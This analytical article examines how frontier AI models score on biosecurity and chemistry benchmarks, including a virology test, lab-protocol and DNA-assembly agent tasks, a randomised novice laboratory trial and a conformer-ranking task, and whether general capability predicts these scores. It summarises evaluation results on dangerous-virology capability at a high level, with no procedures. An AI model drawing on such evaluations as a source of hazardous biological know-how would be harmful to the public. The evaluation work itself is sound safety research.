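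The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built the VCT with the Center for AI Safety. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 expert virologists also helped build it. The test has 322 questions, and a model gets a question right only by selecting every correct answer, which keeps scores low. If a question lists five statements and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, it will get the whole question right only 33% of the time. At 90% per statement, it will do so 59% of the time. A score of 50% on the VCT may therefore reflect better knowledge than 65% on an ordinary multiple-choice test, so it makes more sense to compare how the two tests rank the models than to compare their scores.

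*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts when both answered the same questions. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai says that even the older GPT-4o matched the median virologist.

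The VCT is mostly a procedure task, but a model could improve on it by recalling more facts, reasoning better about them or reading images more accurately. One comparison suggests that biology scores don't depend only on exposure to biology. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), two OpenAI models, gpt-oss and o4-mini, performed similarly on both general and biology benchmarks, although gpt-oss had half as much biology in its pre-training data, which may still have been plenty.

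*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, compares general capability with performance on procedure tasks more directly. More capable models made fewer errors on ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about faulty protocols, and on BioLP-Bench, another test of laboratory protocols. However, only half of the capability score measures general capability. The other half comes from benchmarks in the relevant field, which for biology include LAB-Bench. A model with unusually good biology knowledge and ordinary reasoning would get a higher capability score and also make fewer protocol errors, so the pattern could appear even if general reasoning had no effect.

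In the same report, reasoning versions of models often did better on the protocol questions than the ordinary versions. This is more useful evidence, because a reasoning version usually shares most of its factual knowledge with the ordinary version. But it doesn't isolate reasoning completely, since the additional training may have included scientific problems.

### Biology scores in 2026

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the VCT and three newer question sets. Two follow the VCT's design. The third, World Class Biology (WCB), has 96 open-ended questions about things only a few leading experts know.

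| Test | Content | Score | Position among the models tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Practical virology | 52.0% | Highest |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | Behind Claude Opus 4, which refused more than half of the questions |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work on high-concern viruses | 64.7% | Behind Claude Opus 4, which refused over 90%, and GPT-5.4, which refused 35% |
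| WCB | Rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | Behind GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, which each refused about 16% |

SecureBio keeps the three newer tests private (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*), so contamination probably doesn't explain the high scores, though the model may have been trained on similar questions. The model outscored every human expert on the first three tests and all but one on WCB, who had answered just two questions in their own field.

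GPT-5.5 ranked first on practical virology but fourth on rare knowledge, behind three older models from the same company. These rankings depend on how SecureBio treats refusals, because it compares models by their accuracy on only the questions they answer. If the rankings reflected real differences in ability, they would count against the idea that one number can describe a model's ability in biology.

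Suppose a model would get 80% of 50 routine questions right and 40% of 50 alarming ones, or 60% overall. If it refuses all the alarming questions, it scores 80% if the evaluator excludes refusals and 40% if the evaluator marks them wrong. Both scores are 20 points away from its actual ability. Something like this probably explains why Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, outscored a model almost a year newer on a test where it answered fewer than one question in ten.

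Refusals could also explain the order on WCB. On the questions they answered, GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 56.2%. Counting refusals as wrong would lower these scores to about 48% and 47%. The GPT-5.5 version refused only 4.9% of questions and would still score at least 50%, ahead of both. The differences are also small for a test of 96 questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, another set of 96 questions of the same kind could easily change a score near 50% by five points.

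### SecureBio's index and general capability

SecureBio also publishes a dashboard of biology results, with more than a dozen measures of models from nine companies over more than three years. SecureBio combines these measures into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the ECI. In SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, the index rises clearly over successive generations of models. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers added safeguards, so the index reflects refusals to answer as well as ability.

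Nobody appears to have published a correlation between this index and the ECI or any other measure of general capability. Cai says trends in other domains "seem to be lining up with bio", and SecureBio charts biology scores against cybersecurity scores. Both compare capabilities that have risen over the same few years.

The correlation between the two indices would therefore probably be high, but hard to interpret. Both indices rise over time, which would increase the correlation, while refusals would reduce it, especially among the newest and most capable models. Because the biology index combines knowledge and procedure tasks, the correlation also wouldn't show whether both follow general capability equally closely. A better test would compare models released within a few months of each other and calculate a separate correlation for each kind of task, with refusals handled separately.

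### Why models lose points on LABBench2

Laurent and colleagues found that scores dropped by 26 to 46 percentage points from LAB-Bench to LABBench2 in every model and every family of tasks that the two benchmarks share. Unequal drops can change how models rank, but this range is not evidence that any two models changed places, because it covers differences between kinds of task as well as between models.

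The questions about scientific figures come in three versions. In the easiest, the model receives the figure as an image. In the second, it receives the whole paper and has to find the right figure, and in the hardest it has to find the paper too. Accuracy falls from each version to the next, although reading the figure requires the same reasoning in all three, so the additional difficulty comes from searching and from handling long documents. Laurent and colleagues conclude that better reasoning alone will not be enough for this kind of work.

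The questions about scientific databases are another example. Laurent and colleagues used a language model to analyse 1,000 recent biology preprints to find out which databases researchers use, then added others that experts suggested, for a total of 43. Experts wrote questions whose answers appear only in specific records. These questions were among the hardest on LABBench2 for models, even with web search, because the models had to work through unfamiliar identifiers and several entries with similar names. Someone who reasons very well but has never used these databases would also struggle.

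Tools can also reduce the differences between models. On questions about DNA sequences, Laurent and colleagues found that access to tools, probably the ability to run code, acted as a "great equalizer". One such question asks what share of a sequence consists of the letters G and C. Stronger models may be better at counting possibly thousands of letters accurately without code, but any model that can write and run a one-line program gets the right answer. If all the models then score about the same, their scores will correlate only weakly with general capability, even if general capability determined the scores without tools.

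Technical problems can also affect the models' ranking. GPT-5.2 Pro scored lower because it could not accept some of the files through OpenAI's interface. The benchmark also has only 14 tasks on designing complete DNA-cloning procedures, so each is worth about seven percentage points, and two models that differ by one task may be equally able.

All the models did worst on sequence questions about one stretch of a longer sequence, and better on those about the whole sequence. This shared weakness doesn't count against a general factor, because a task can be hard for every model and still leave their scores in the usual order.

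### Documented methods and new analysis

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents, which can run programs and check their work before submitting an answer. One task was to design DNA fragments that would join into a given sequence, and another was to write code for a laboratory robot that joins such fragments. Both rely on published methods, but the third task had none and required new analysis. Eight models attempted each task ten times and could earn partial credit. The scores below leave out refusals.

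| Model | Fragment design | Laboratory robot | Task requiring new analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (refused over half) | 0.93 | Refused over 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (refused over half) | 1.00 | Refused all |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (refused over half) | 0.90 | Refused all |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.73 | Refused all |
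| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Human experts (mean) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Liu and colleagues did not report the rank correlation between fragment design and the robot task, but it can be calculated from these figures. It is about -0.35 across all eight models, and about -0.21 without the three that refused more than half of the fragment questions. The median correlation in Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* is +0.73. The two tasks may therefore require different abilities, even though they belong to the same field and the same laboratory procedure.

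But the correlation depends almost entirely on Claude Sonnet 4, which ranked first of the remaining five models on fragment design and last on the robot task. If we also leave it out, the correlation among the other four (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5) is +0.63. Even with all five, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly -0.9 to +0.8, which includes Epoch AI's median. The robot scores are also imprecise, with standard errors of 0.11 to 0.14 for the four lowest. The table is therefore compatible with almost any relationship between the two tasks, and it has no general benchmark to compare either with.

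The differences in average score between tasks are clearer. The four models that did not refuse the unfamiliar task averaged 0.85 on fragment design, 0.70 on the robot task and 0.55 on the unfamiliar one. Liu and colleagues infer that models know established methods well but are weaker at applying their knowledge creatively to new problems. This suggests that if general tests mostly reward familiar methods, a general score could predict performance well on documented procedures but be misleading for undocumented ones.

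The inference is plausible but rests on very few tasks. Qwen3.5 scored the same on the robot task and the unfamiliar one, so the gap between those two comes from the other three models. The tasks also differ in their scoring criteria, not only in documentation. Human experts averaged 0.22 on the unfamiliar task, about the same as on the robot task, which is partial evidence that the unfamiliar task wasn't simply harder for everyone. But SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* points out that models outpaced people most consistently in coding. Poor programming could have lowered the human scores on the robot task and hidden a real difference in difficulty.

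GPT-5.5 also did slightly worse here than on the question sets. In SecureBio's pre-release test, it matched or beat GPT-5.4 on all three tasks but didn't get the top score on any. SecureBio's reviewers thought its biological reasoning was strong but noticed simple errors, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. An agent needs to get every step right, so a small programming mistake can lose it credit even when its biology is correct.

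Liu and colleagues also tested whether the robot results held outside a simulation. They gave o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, the instructions for a DNA-assembly kit and photographs of the robot, and a human assistant ran the code it wrote. When the code failed to start, the assistant copied the error message back to the model, which corrected the mistake. All three attempts produced the right DNA. The success rate was lower in the simulation, possibly because the model did not always check its work. A benchmark can therefore understate what a model achieves with a little practical support.

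### A trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models with high benchmark scores help people without laboratory training. They recruited 153 novices in the Boston area, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Hong and colleagues chose these models for their scores on ProtocolQA, the VCT and questions about cloning.

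Over eight weeks, from June to August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The organisers gave them goals but no protocols, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

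The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). This difference was far from statistically significant, and the groups did not differ significantly on any single task either. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the language-model group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. That gap was significant only among people who attended nearly all the sessions.

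So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, but only about 7% of the internet group finished. Doubling the odds of finishing would have raised that to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The lack of a significant difference is therefore much weaker evidence that the models don't help than it would have been if a third of the participants had finished.

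Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates a typical effect while allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that people were 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task with language models as without them. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. The estimated probability of a positive effect was 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

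Partial progress also suggested some benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the language-model group than of the other group reached the step. The language-model group also finished growing cells about six days earlier. Language models seem to have helped people start and get through the early stages, but they did not clearly help people finish.

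### Why high scores did not bring more success

The benchmarks measure how well a model answers expert-written questions. A novice has to think of the question, describe the problem accurately, notice when the answer is wrong and carry out the work by hand. If a novice's cells are dying because of contamination, but the novice tells the model only that they are growing slowly, the model may give sound advice about the wrong problem, even if it would have identified contamination in an expert-written question. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often lack the knowledge to judge an answer or ask a good follow-up question.

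Records of participants' activity partly support this explanation. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, even though several tasks depended on how something looked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model or other resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that are hard to describe in text. People who used the models more did not succeed more often at growing cells, but this is weak evidence about the models' value because those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

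The models also made mistakes of their own. They gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when participants were assembling DNA, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The language-model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to request the right ones. Laurent and colleagues found a similar weakness on LABBench2, where models often mishandled long, exact sequences. An average biology score could have hidden this problem, but the detailed benchmark revealed it.

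Participants' own reasoning ability also seems to have mattered. In the internet group, people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, with an odds ratio of 1.95. In the language-model group the ratio was 1.84, but it was not statistically significant. The trial found no sign that access to the models reduced the better reasoners' advantage, although a trial of this size could have missed a moderate reduction.

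These results are a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a direct estimate of practical help, but they don't show that the scores are irrelevant to it. Everyone in the language-model group could choose freely among the leading models, so the trial compared access with no access rather than stronger models with weaker ones. A model scoring 45% on the VCT might help novices considerably more than one scoring 25%, even if neither helps very much. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to models with different scores.

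The trial also doesn't show how much the models of 2026 help. Most of it took place before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1 became available only in the last week. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, or for systems with extra tools such as laboratory automation. Users may also have become better at getting help from language models since then. On the VCT, o3, which participants could use from the start, scored 43.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026. No published trial appears to have measured whether such a gain makes a novice more likely to succeed in the laboratory.

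## A chemistry task that tracks abstract reasoning scores

In *Human Language Shapes the Emerging Physical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Semakin, Losev and colleagues (2026) tested 28 language models on a task about the shapes of molecules and correlated the results with the models' scores on other benchmarks. The highest correlation was with ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test whose coloured-grid puzzles involve no chemistry. GPQA Diamond, which includes chemistry questions, correlated less strongly. None of the biology studies compared models' scores with a test of abstract reasoning.

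### Ranking the shapes of a molecule

Conformers are the different shapes a molecule can take when parts of it rotate around some of its bonds. The atoms and bonds stay the same, but a chain of atoms may be stretched out in one conformer and curled up in another. Each conformer has its own energy, and those with lower energy are more stable. Curling up might lower the energy by bringing together atoms that attract each other, or raise it by crowding atoms that repel each other.

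Each prompt described 30 conformers of one molecule as lists of atoms with 3D coordinates, about 29,000 characters in all. The model had to rank the conformers from most to least stable and explain its reasoning, without using tools. The prompt did not give the molecule's name, the energies or the bonds between atoms, but it suggested effects to consider, such as ring strain and hydrogen bonds. The task covered 27 molecules (810 conformers), and each model ranked every set three times, with the conformers listed in a different random order each time.

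Semakin and colleagues took the correct order from quantum-chemical calculations. They counted only pairs of conformers at least 2 kilocalories per mole apart, because smaller differences are less reliable. At room temperature, a gap of that size would make the more stable shape roughly 30 times as common, other things being equal. For ten molecules, they repeated the calculations with a more accurate and more computationally demanding method, which gave the same order for every pair above the threshold.

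The score is Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs counted. Suppose conformers A, B, C and D have energies of 0, 1, 3 and 6. A and B are too close in energy for their pair to count, which leaves five pairs. A model that answers B, A, D, C gets four right and one wrong (C and D), so its tau is (4 − 1) / 5, or 0.6. Random guessing averages 0, and a fully reversed order scores −1.

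### Controls against recall

Most of the molecules came from GEOM, a public dataset that also lists energies, so the models could have seen the answers in training. Semakin and colleagues rotated every conformer at random, which changes all the coordinates but not the shape, so a model could not succeed by matching the coordinates in the prompt to ones it had memorised.

They also tested recall directly by giving 13 models one conformer of each of the 25 GEOM molecules and asking for its energy above that of the molecule's most stable conformer. The prompts encouraged the models to use recall. The estimates were inaccurate, and their accuracy did not correlate strongly with how well the models ranked conformers. The benchmark also includes two molecules whose conformers are absent from public data.

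These controls make it unlikely that the high scores come from memorised energies. They don't rule out test-task training, because a developer could have trained a model on other molecular geometries. Two new molecules are too few to measure how much that would help.

### Scores against the force fields

For comparison, Semakin and colleagues ranked the same conformers with three force fields. A force field is a formula that estimates a molecule's energy from the positions of its atoms, for example by adding up penalties for bent or twisted bonds. The last column converts tau into the average share of conformer pairs ranked in the right order.

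| Method | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| MMFF94 (force field) | 0.93 | 96.5% |
| GFN-FF (force field) | 0.72 | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.67 | 83.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| UFF (force field) | 0.23 | 61.5% |

GFN-FF is the fairest comparison because, like the language models, it worked from coordinates alone, while UFF and MMFF94 also received the bonds. UFF should be easy to beat because the version used here ignores electrical attraction between atoms. Even so, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 beat it by a statistically significant margin. GPT-6 Astra's lead was 0.44, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.79. The interval is wide because scores vary greatly across only 27 molecules. Most models from 2024 and early 2025 ranked conformers little better than chance.

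### The hydrogen-bond shortcut

A hydrogen bond is an attraction between a hydrogen atom attached to one atom and a second atom nearby, both usually oxygen or nitrogen. A hydrogen bond within a molecule typically stabilises a shape by a few kilocalories per mole. It is fairly easy to find from atomic coordinates because it depends mainly on a few atoms being close together.

In 805 of the 3,802 scored pairs, the two conformers have different numbers of hydrogen bonds. The conformer with more hydrogen bonds is more stable in 715 of these pairs and less stable in the other 90. GPT-5 was the first model to get nearly all of the 715 right, and many later models did the same. But the better a model did on the 715 pairs, the more consistently it got the other 90 wrong. Even GPT-6 Astra scored -0.72 on those 90, meaning it put about 86% of them in the wrong order, compared with the 50% expected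 from random guessing.

The models seem to have learnt the rule that more hydrogen bonds mean more stability, and they apply it even where other effects outweigh it. The size of the error is uncertain because there are so few exceptions, and a different definition of a hydrogen bond would reclassify some borderline pairs. The GFN-FF force field also did no better than chance on the exceptions, so they are hard for some physical formulas too, but the models erred consistently in one direction.

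This error barely affects the overall score. If every pair counted equally, a model that got all 90 exceptions wrong and everything else right would score (3,712 − 90) / 3,802, or 0.95, which is higher than the best force field. The overall score can therefore rise with general capability while a systematic error persists. A benchmark made only of the 90 exceptions would probably correlate *negatively* with general capability, even though it would cover the same molecules and chemistry.

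The shortcut doesn't fully explain the models' scores. On the 2,997 pairs with equal numbers of hydrogen bonds, where counting doesn't help, GPT-6 Astra still scored 0.66 and UFF scored 0.42. Hydrogen bonds can differ in strength, though, so a model could still gain something by judging which are stronger.

Many models did better on these equal-count pairs when their explanations mentioned hydrogen bonds often. For GPT-5, tau rose from near 0 for molecules with few mentions to about 0.5 for those with many. Mentions of ring strain showed no such relation to accuracy. Semakin and colleagues infer that models reason best about physical effects that scientists have described precisely in words. But ring strain is also harder to calculate, because it adds up many small distortions across a molecule, and that difficulty alone could explain the pattern. Using the right terms is also not enough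 for accuracy, since the weakest models used them often and still ranked conformers badly.

### Correlations with other benchmarks

Semakin and colleagues used only the equal-count pairs in their main comparison with other benchmarks, so the counting shortcut does not affect the result. They also report correlations for all 3,802 pairs. The intervals below were calculated with Fisher's transformation, assuming the models are independent.

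| Predictor | Models | R squared, equal-count pairs | 95% interval | R squared, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 15 | 0.83 | 0.56 to 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Cost of running the model on the task | 17 | 0.82 | 0.57 to 0.93 | 0.70 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 15 | 0.70 | 0.32 to 0.89 | 0.82 |
| SciCode | 20 | 0.65 | 0.32 to 0.85 | 0.73 |
| GPQA Diamond | 25 | 0.55 | 0.24 to 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Number of parameters | 16 | 0.23 | 0 to 0.62 | 0.26 |

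Fisher's transformation is necessary because a correlation cannot exceed 1, which makes its sampling error lopsided when it is high. The transformation stretches the scale so that the error becomes roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3)

For ARC-AGI-2, r is the square root of 0.83, or 0.911, so z is 1.533. With 15 models, the standard error is 1 / √12, or 0.289. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of z gives a range from 0.968 to 2.099. This converts back to correlations from 0.75 to 0.97, or an R squared between 0.56 and 0.94. ARC-AGI-2 could therefore account for anywhere from just over half of the variation to nearly all of it.

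The true uncertainty is larger because the models are not independent. Nine of the 28 are Qwen models, four are OpenAI models, and four are Anthropic's Claude models. A second model from the same family adds less information than an unrelated one would. Nobody knows how many independent models the 15 are equivalent to, but if the number were eight, for example, the interval for R squared would widen to between 0.33 and 0.97.

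A few exceptional models may also have a large influence on the result. On the equal-count pairs, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.66, while Gemini 3.6 Flash, which came third on the overall score, scored 0.34, and many of the others were near 0. If 13 models have completely unrelated scores on two tests, adding two models that are each five standard deviations above the rest on both tests raises R squared from 0 to 0.59. A high R squared could therefore partly reflect the two best models' large lead on both tests, and be much weaker evidence about the order of the others.

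The low correlation for parameter count isn't directly comparable with the others because only 16 models have a published size. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Opus 5 is among them, so range restriction may have lowered the correlation. Still, size clearly isn't sufficient. Some models with 30 billion parameters or fewer did almost as well as Kimi K3, which has 2,800 billion.

### Why a puzzle test might predict better than a science test

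ARC-AGI-2 and the conformer task both require spatial reasoning about numbers in text, which GPQA Diamond mostly does not. A language model usually receives an ARC puzzle as a grid of numbers and has to work out which cells are adjacent and what pattern they form. In the conformer task, it receives lists of coordinates and has to work out which atoms are close together. Recalling facts also helps less on these two tasks than on GPQA Diamond. If these similarities explain the high correlation, ARC-AGI-2 might predict scores on other geometric tasks well but predict scores on virology or laboratory protocols poorly.

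The difference could also come from the ceiling effect on GPQA Diamond, because conformer scores differ most among the strongest models. Some weaker models also score better on GPQA Diamond than their conformer rankings suggest. Four Qwen models fall clearly below the line, and R squared rises from 0.55 to 0.61 without them. But Semakin and colleagues excluded these four after seeing the results, so the higher figure is not independent evidence.

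Long reasoning may also help on both tasks. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, from ARC Prize, which runs the puzzles, plots the same model at different levels of reasoning, and scores typically rise with reasoning time before levelling off. On the conformer task, Qwen 3.8 27B wrote four times as much reasoning text as the older Qwen 3.6 27B, which is the same size, and scored about 0.32 overall, compared with 0.12. The two models also differ in training, so this comparison can't show that the extra reasoning caused the improvement.

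The high correlation with cost fits this explanation, but cost is a poor measure of reasoning. It depends on how much text a model processes and on the developer's prices, which may be higher for better models. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $48.69 to run on the task and scored 0.30 on the equal-count pairs, while Gemini 3.6 Flash cost $26.35 and scored 0.34. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 cost nearly ten times as much per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle as Gemini 3 Flash Preview but scored only four percentage points higher.

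An ARC score may also reflect more than reasoning. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how much relevant knowledge they have, which makes new kinds of contamination possible. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful solutions. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that something like this has probably happened with both earlier puzzle sets, whether or not developers intended it. One piece of evidence is that Gemini 3 used ARC's number-to-colour code correctly, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

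Training on puzzles alone should weaken the correlation with conformer ranking, because it would raise ARC scores without teaching any chemistry. Puzzle training would strengthen the correlation if the developers who did the most of it also trained most heavily on scientific problems, because ARC scores would then partly reflect how much training each developer could afford.

The published correlations cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also don't establish that ARC-AGI-2 is a better predictor than GPQA Diamond, because their intervals overlap and the two figures come from different sets of models. A fairer comparison would use only models with scores on both benchmarks. The ranking of predictors also depends on which chemistry questions are included. ARC-AGI-2 is well ahead of ARC-AGI-1 on the equal-count pairs, but the two are almost tied (0.83 and 0.82) across all pairs.

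### General progress as an explanation

Semakin and colleagues think the correlation between abstract reasoning and conformer ranking "most likely reflects general progress across model generations", which requires no specific link between the tasks. They do not claim that better abstract reasoning causes better ranking. When they discuss the results for all pairs, they lean towards a more ambitious interpretation, that the task measures a "transferable capacity to apply scientific knowledge". The two interpretations are compatible if that capacity is part of what improved between generations.

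General progress is a plausible explanation for the correlation, but release date alone is not enough. Across all 28 models, a linear trend with release date accounts for about 44% of the variation in scores on the equal-count pairs. If that trend were the only link between the conformer scores and ARC-AGI-2, R squared between them could not exceed 0.44, but it is 0.83. This argument is rough, since the 15 models with ARC scores may follow release date more closely than the full 28 do. But models of similar age also differ a lot, with the nine released between 30 June and 3 September 2026 scoring from 0.20 to 0.66.

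One could test this by comparing how those nine models rank on ARC-AGI-2 and on the conformer task. Because the models were released so close together, general progress over time could explain little of any agreement. However, a correlation among nine models has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and some may not have ARC scores.

A more informative test would control for general capability as well as release date. Researchers could estimate each model's general capability from benchmarks that include neither ARC puzzles nor chemistry, use it to predict both the ARC-AGI-2 score and the conformer score, and check whether the residuals correlate. Models that do better on ARC-AGI-2 than their general capability predicts should also do better on conformers if abstract or spatial reasoning matters in its own right, but not if general progress is the whole explanation. With only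 15 models, the correlation between residuals would need to exceed about 0.53 to be significant, so the test could easily miss a moderate link. Semakin and colleagues have published their prompts, geometries and model rankings, so other researchers can add models.

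## Model size, release date and shared ancestry as common causes

Semakin and colleagues thought that puzzle scores and conformer rankings most likely rise together because of general progress across model generations. Newer models are often larger, have trained on more text, and in many cases derive from the same few predecessors. Any of these could raise scores on two unrelated tests at once. Kearns makes the most detailed case about size, in a master's thesis submitted to the University of Oxford in 2025 and posted online in February 2026.

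Kearns argues that factor analysis, which researchers borrowed from psychology, can mislead when applied to language models, because a model's number of parameters predicts its scores on nearly every test. People have no comparable design setting. If researchers run the analysis without data on size, the factor they find and call a capability may simply be size. Earlier results make this plausible. Parameter count accounted for about 25% of the variation in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, and about half of the variation in the comprehension factor in the smaller study by Burnell and colleagues. But size left much of the variation unexplained in both studies.

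### Removing size from the scores

Kearns used data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open-weight models, which stopped taking submissions in March 2025. The data cover 4,395 models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. They include scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks on which early language models did no better than the average person. None of the subtasks tests a scientific field. In one, the model answers questions about a small table of data about penguins, and in another it keeps track of objects that people swap.

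The mean rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between the penguin table task and a similar one about coloured objects. The lowest was 0.11, between judging statements about sport and "web of lies", a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.

Kearns then fitted a curve of score against size for each subtask:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(−a × (ln N − b)))

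Here N is the number of parameters, g is the score from random guessing, a sets the steepness, and b is the logarithm of the size at which a model's score is halfway between g and 100%. On a subtask with two answer options, g is 50%, so the halfway score is 75%. The curves fitted some subtasks better than others, with an R squared of 0.52 for a subtask about jokes made from the names of films and musicians, but only 0.12 for the web of lies.

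Kearns next correlated the residuals from these curves between subtasks, in the same way as the raw scores.

| Measure | Raw scores | After removing size |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation between subtasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Largest eigenvalue (variation along the leading factor) | 11.70 | 9.34 |
| Factors worth keeping, by parallel analysis | 5 | 6 |

The mean correlation fell by a quarter and the leading factor shrank by a fifth. A few pairs of subtasks became slightly negatively correlated, but a model that scored higher than predicted for its size on one subtask still tended to do so on others.

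Size can't be the only thing the subtasks share. If it were, the correlation between two subtasks would be roughly the product of their separate correlations with size. One subtask followed size with an R squared of 0.52, and the other 18 followed it less closely. An R squared of 0.52 corresponds to a correlation of 0.72, so even two subtasks that followed size this closely would correlate with each other at only 0.52. The actual average correlation between subtasks is 0.64.

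### The structured capabilities model

Kearns's own statistical model, which he calls the structured capabilities model, puts size at the start of a chain. Size influences several capabilities, and the capabilities influence the scores:

capability = w × ln N + a part that size does not explain

score = loadings × capabilities + an error specific to the subtask

The ordinary factor models of Burnell and colleagues and of Ilić and Gignac have only the second line. Observational scaling laws use principal components in place of capabilities and have no error term. Kearns also replaced the straight-line relation between capabilities and scores with an S-shaped one. The table below includes RMSEA, which measures how badly a statistical model reproduces the correlations in the data. Values under about 0.06 count as excellent.

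| Relation between capability and score | Size included | RMSEA | Shares of the largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | No | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| S-shaped | No | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| S-shaped | Yes | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Kearns contrasts the first row with the last and concludes that including size reveals the dominant factor to be "illusory". But the middle row, which has no information about size, has almost the same factors as the last row, so the S-shaped curve broke up the dominant factor, not the inclusion of size. Size also accounts for 38%, 55% and 42% of the variation in the three factors in the last row, compared with 47% for the single dominant factor in the first row. And because Kearns allowed the factors to correlate with each other, a general factor could still account for those correlations.

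Including size made RMSEA slightly worse but improved AIC and BIC, two indices that weigh a statistical model's fit against its complexity. The S-shaped version's BIC fell from 222,703 to 219,439, where lower is better. Size therefore helps predict the scores, but it would do so whether it improved each skill separately or raised one general ability.

To test prediction, Kearns held out one subtask at a time and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. Using the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the held-out subtask, he fitted the relation between capabilities and those scores, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. The prediction errors are squared and averaged on a transformed scale, so they don't translate into percentage points.

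| Basis of the prediction | Error on the lower 80% | Error on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Principal components (observational scaling laws) | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

Structured capabilities had a smaller error than principal components on 12 of the 19 held-out subtasks, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). About 70% of the gap between their average errors comes from one subtask, which involves working out when someone could have visited a place.

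Both methods outperformed size alone by much more than they differed from each other, and size was the worst predictor on all 19 subtasks. If the capabilities were only stand-ins for size, they should predict about as well as size does. Kearns's own results are therefore evidence that the scores share something besides size, though it need not be an ability. Two models with 7 billion parameters can differ greatly in how much text they trained on and how carefully their developers prepared it, and both differences could affect many subtasks at once.

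### When size works through ability

Controlling for model size lowers the mean correlation from 0.64 to 0.48, but this drop may overstate how much of the correlation is spurious. Size may raise scores by raising general ability, and if so, controlling for size also removes some of the differences in ability between models.

Suppose that general ability correlates at 0.8 with size, that each of two tests correlates at 0.9 with ability, and that size affects the tests only through ability. The tests then correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and each correlates with size at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Holding size fixed gives a partial correlation of

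(0.81 − 0.72²) / (1 − 0.72²) = 0.61

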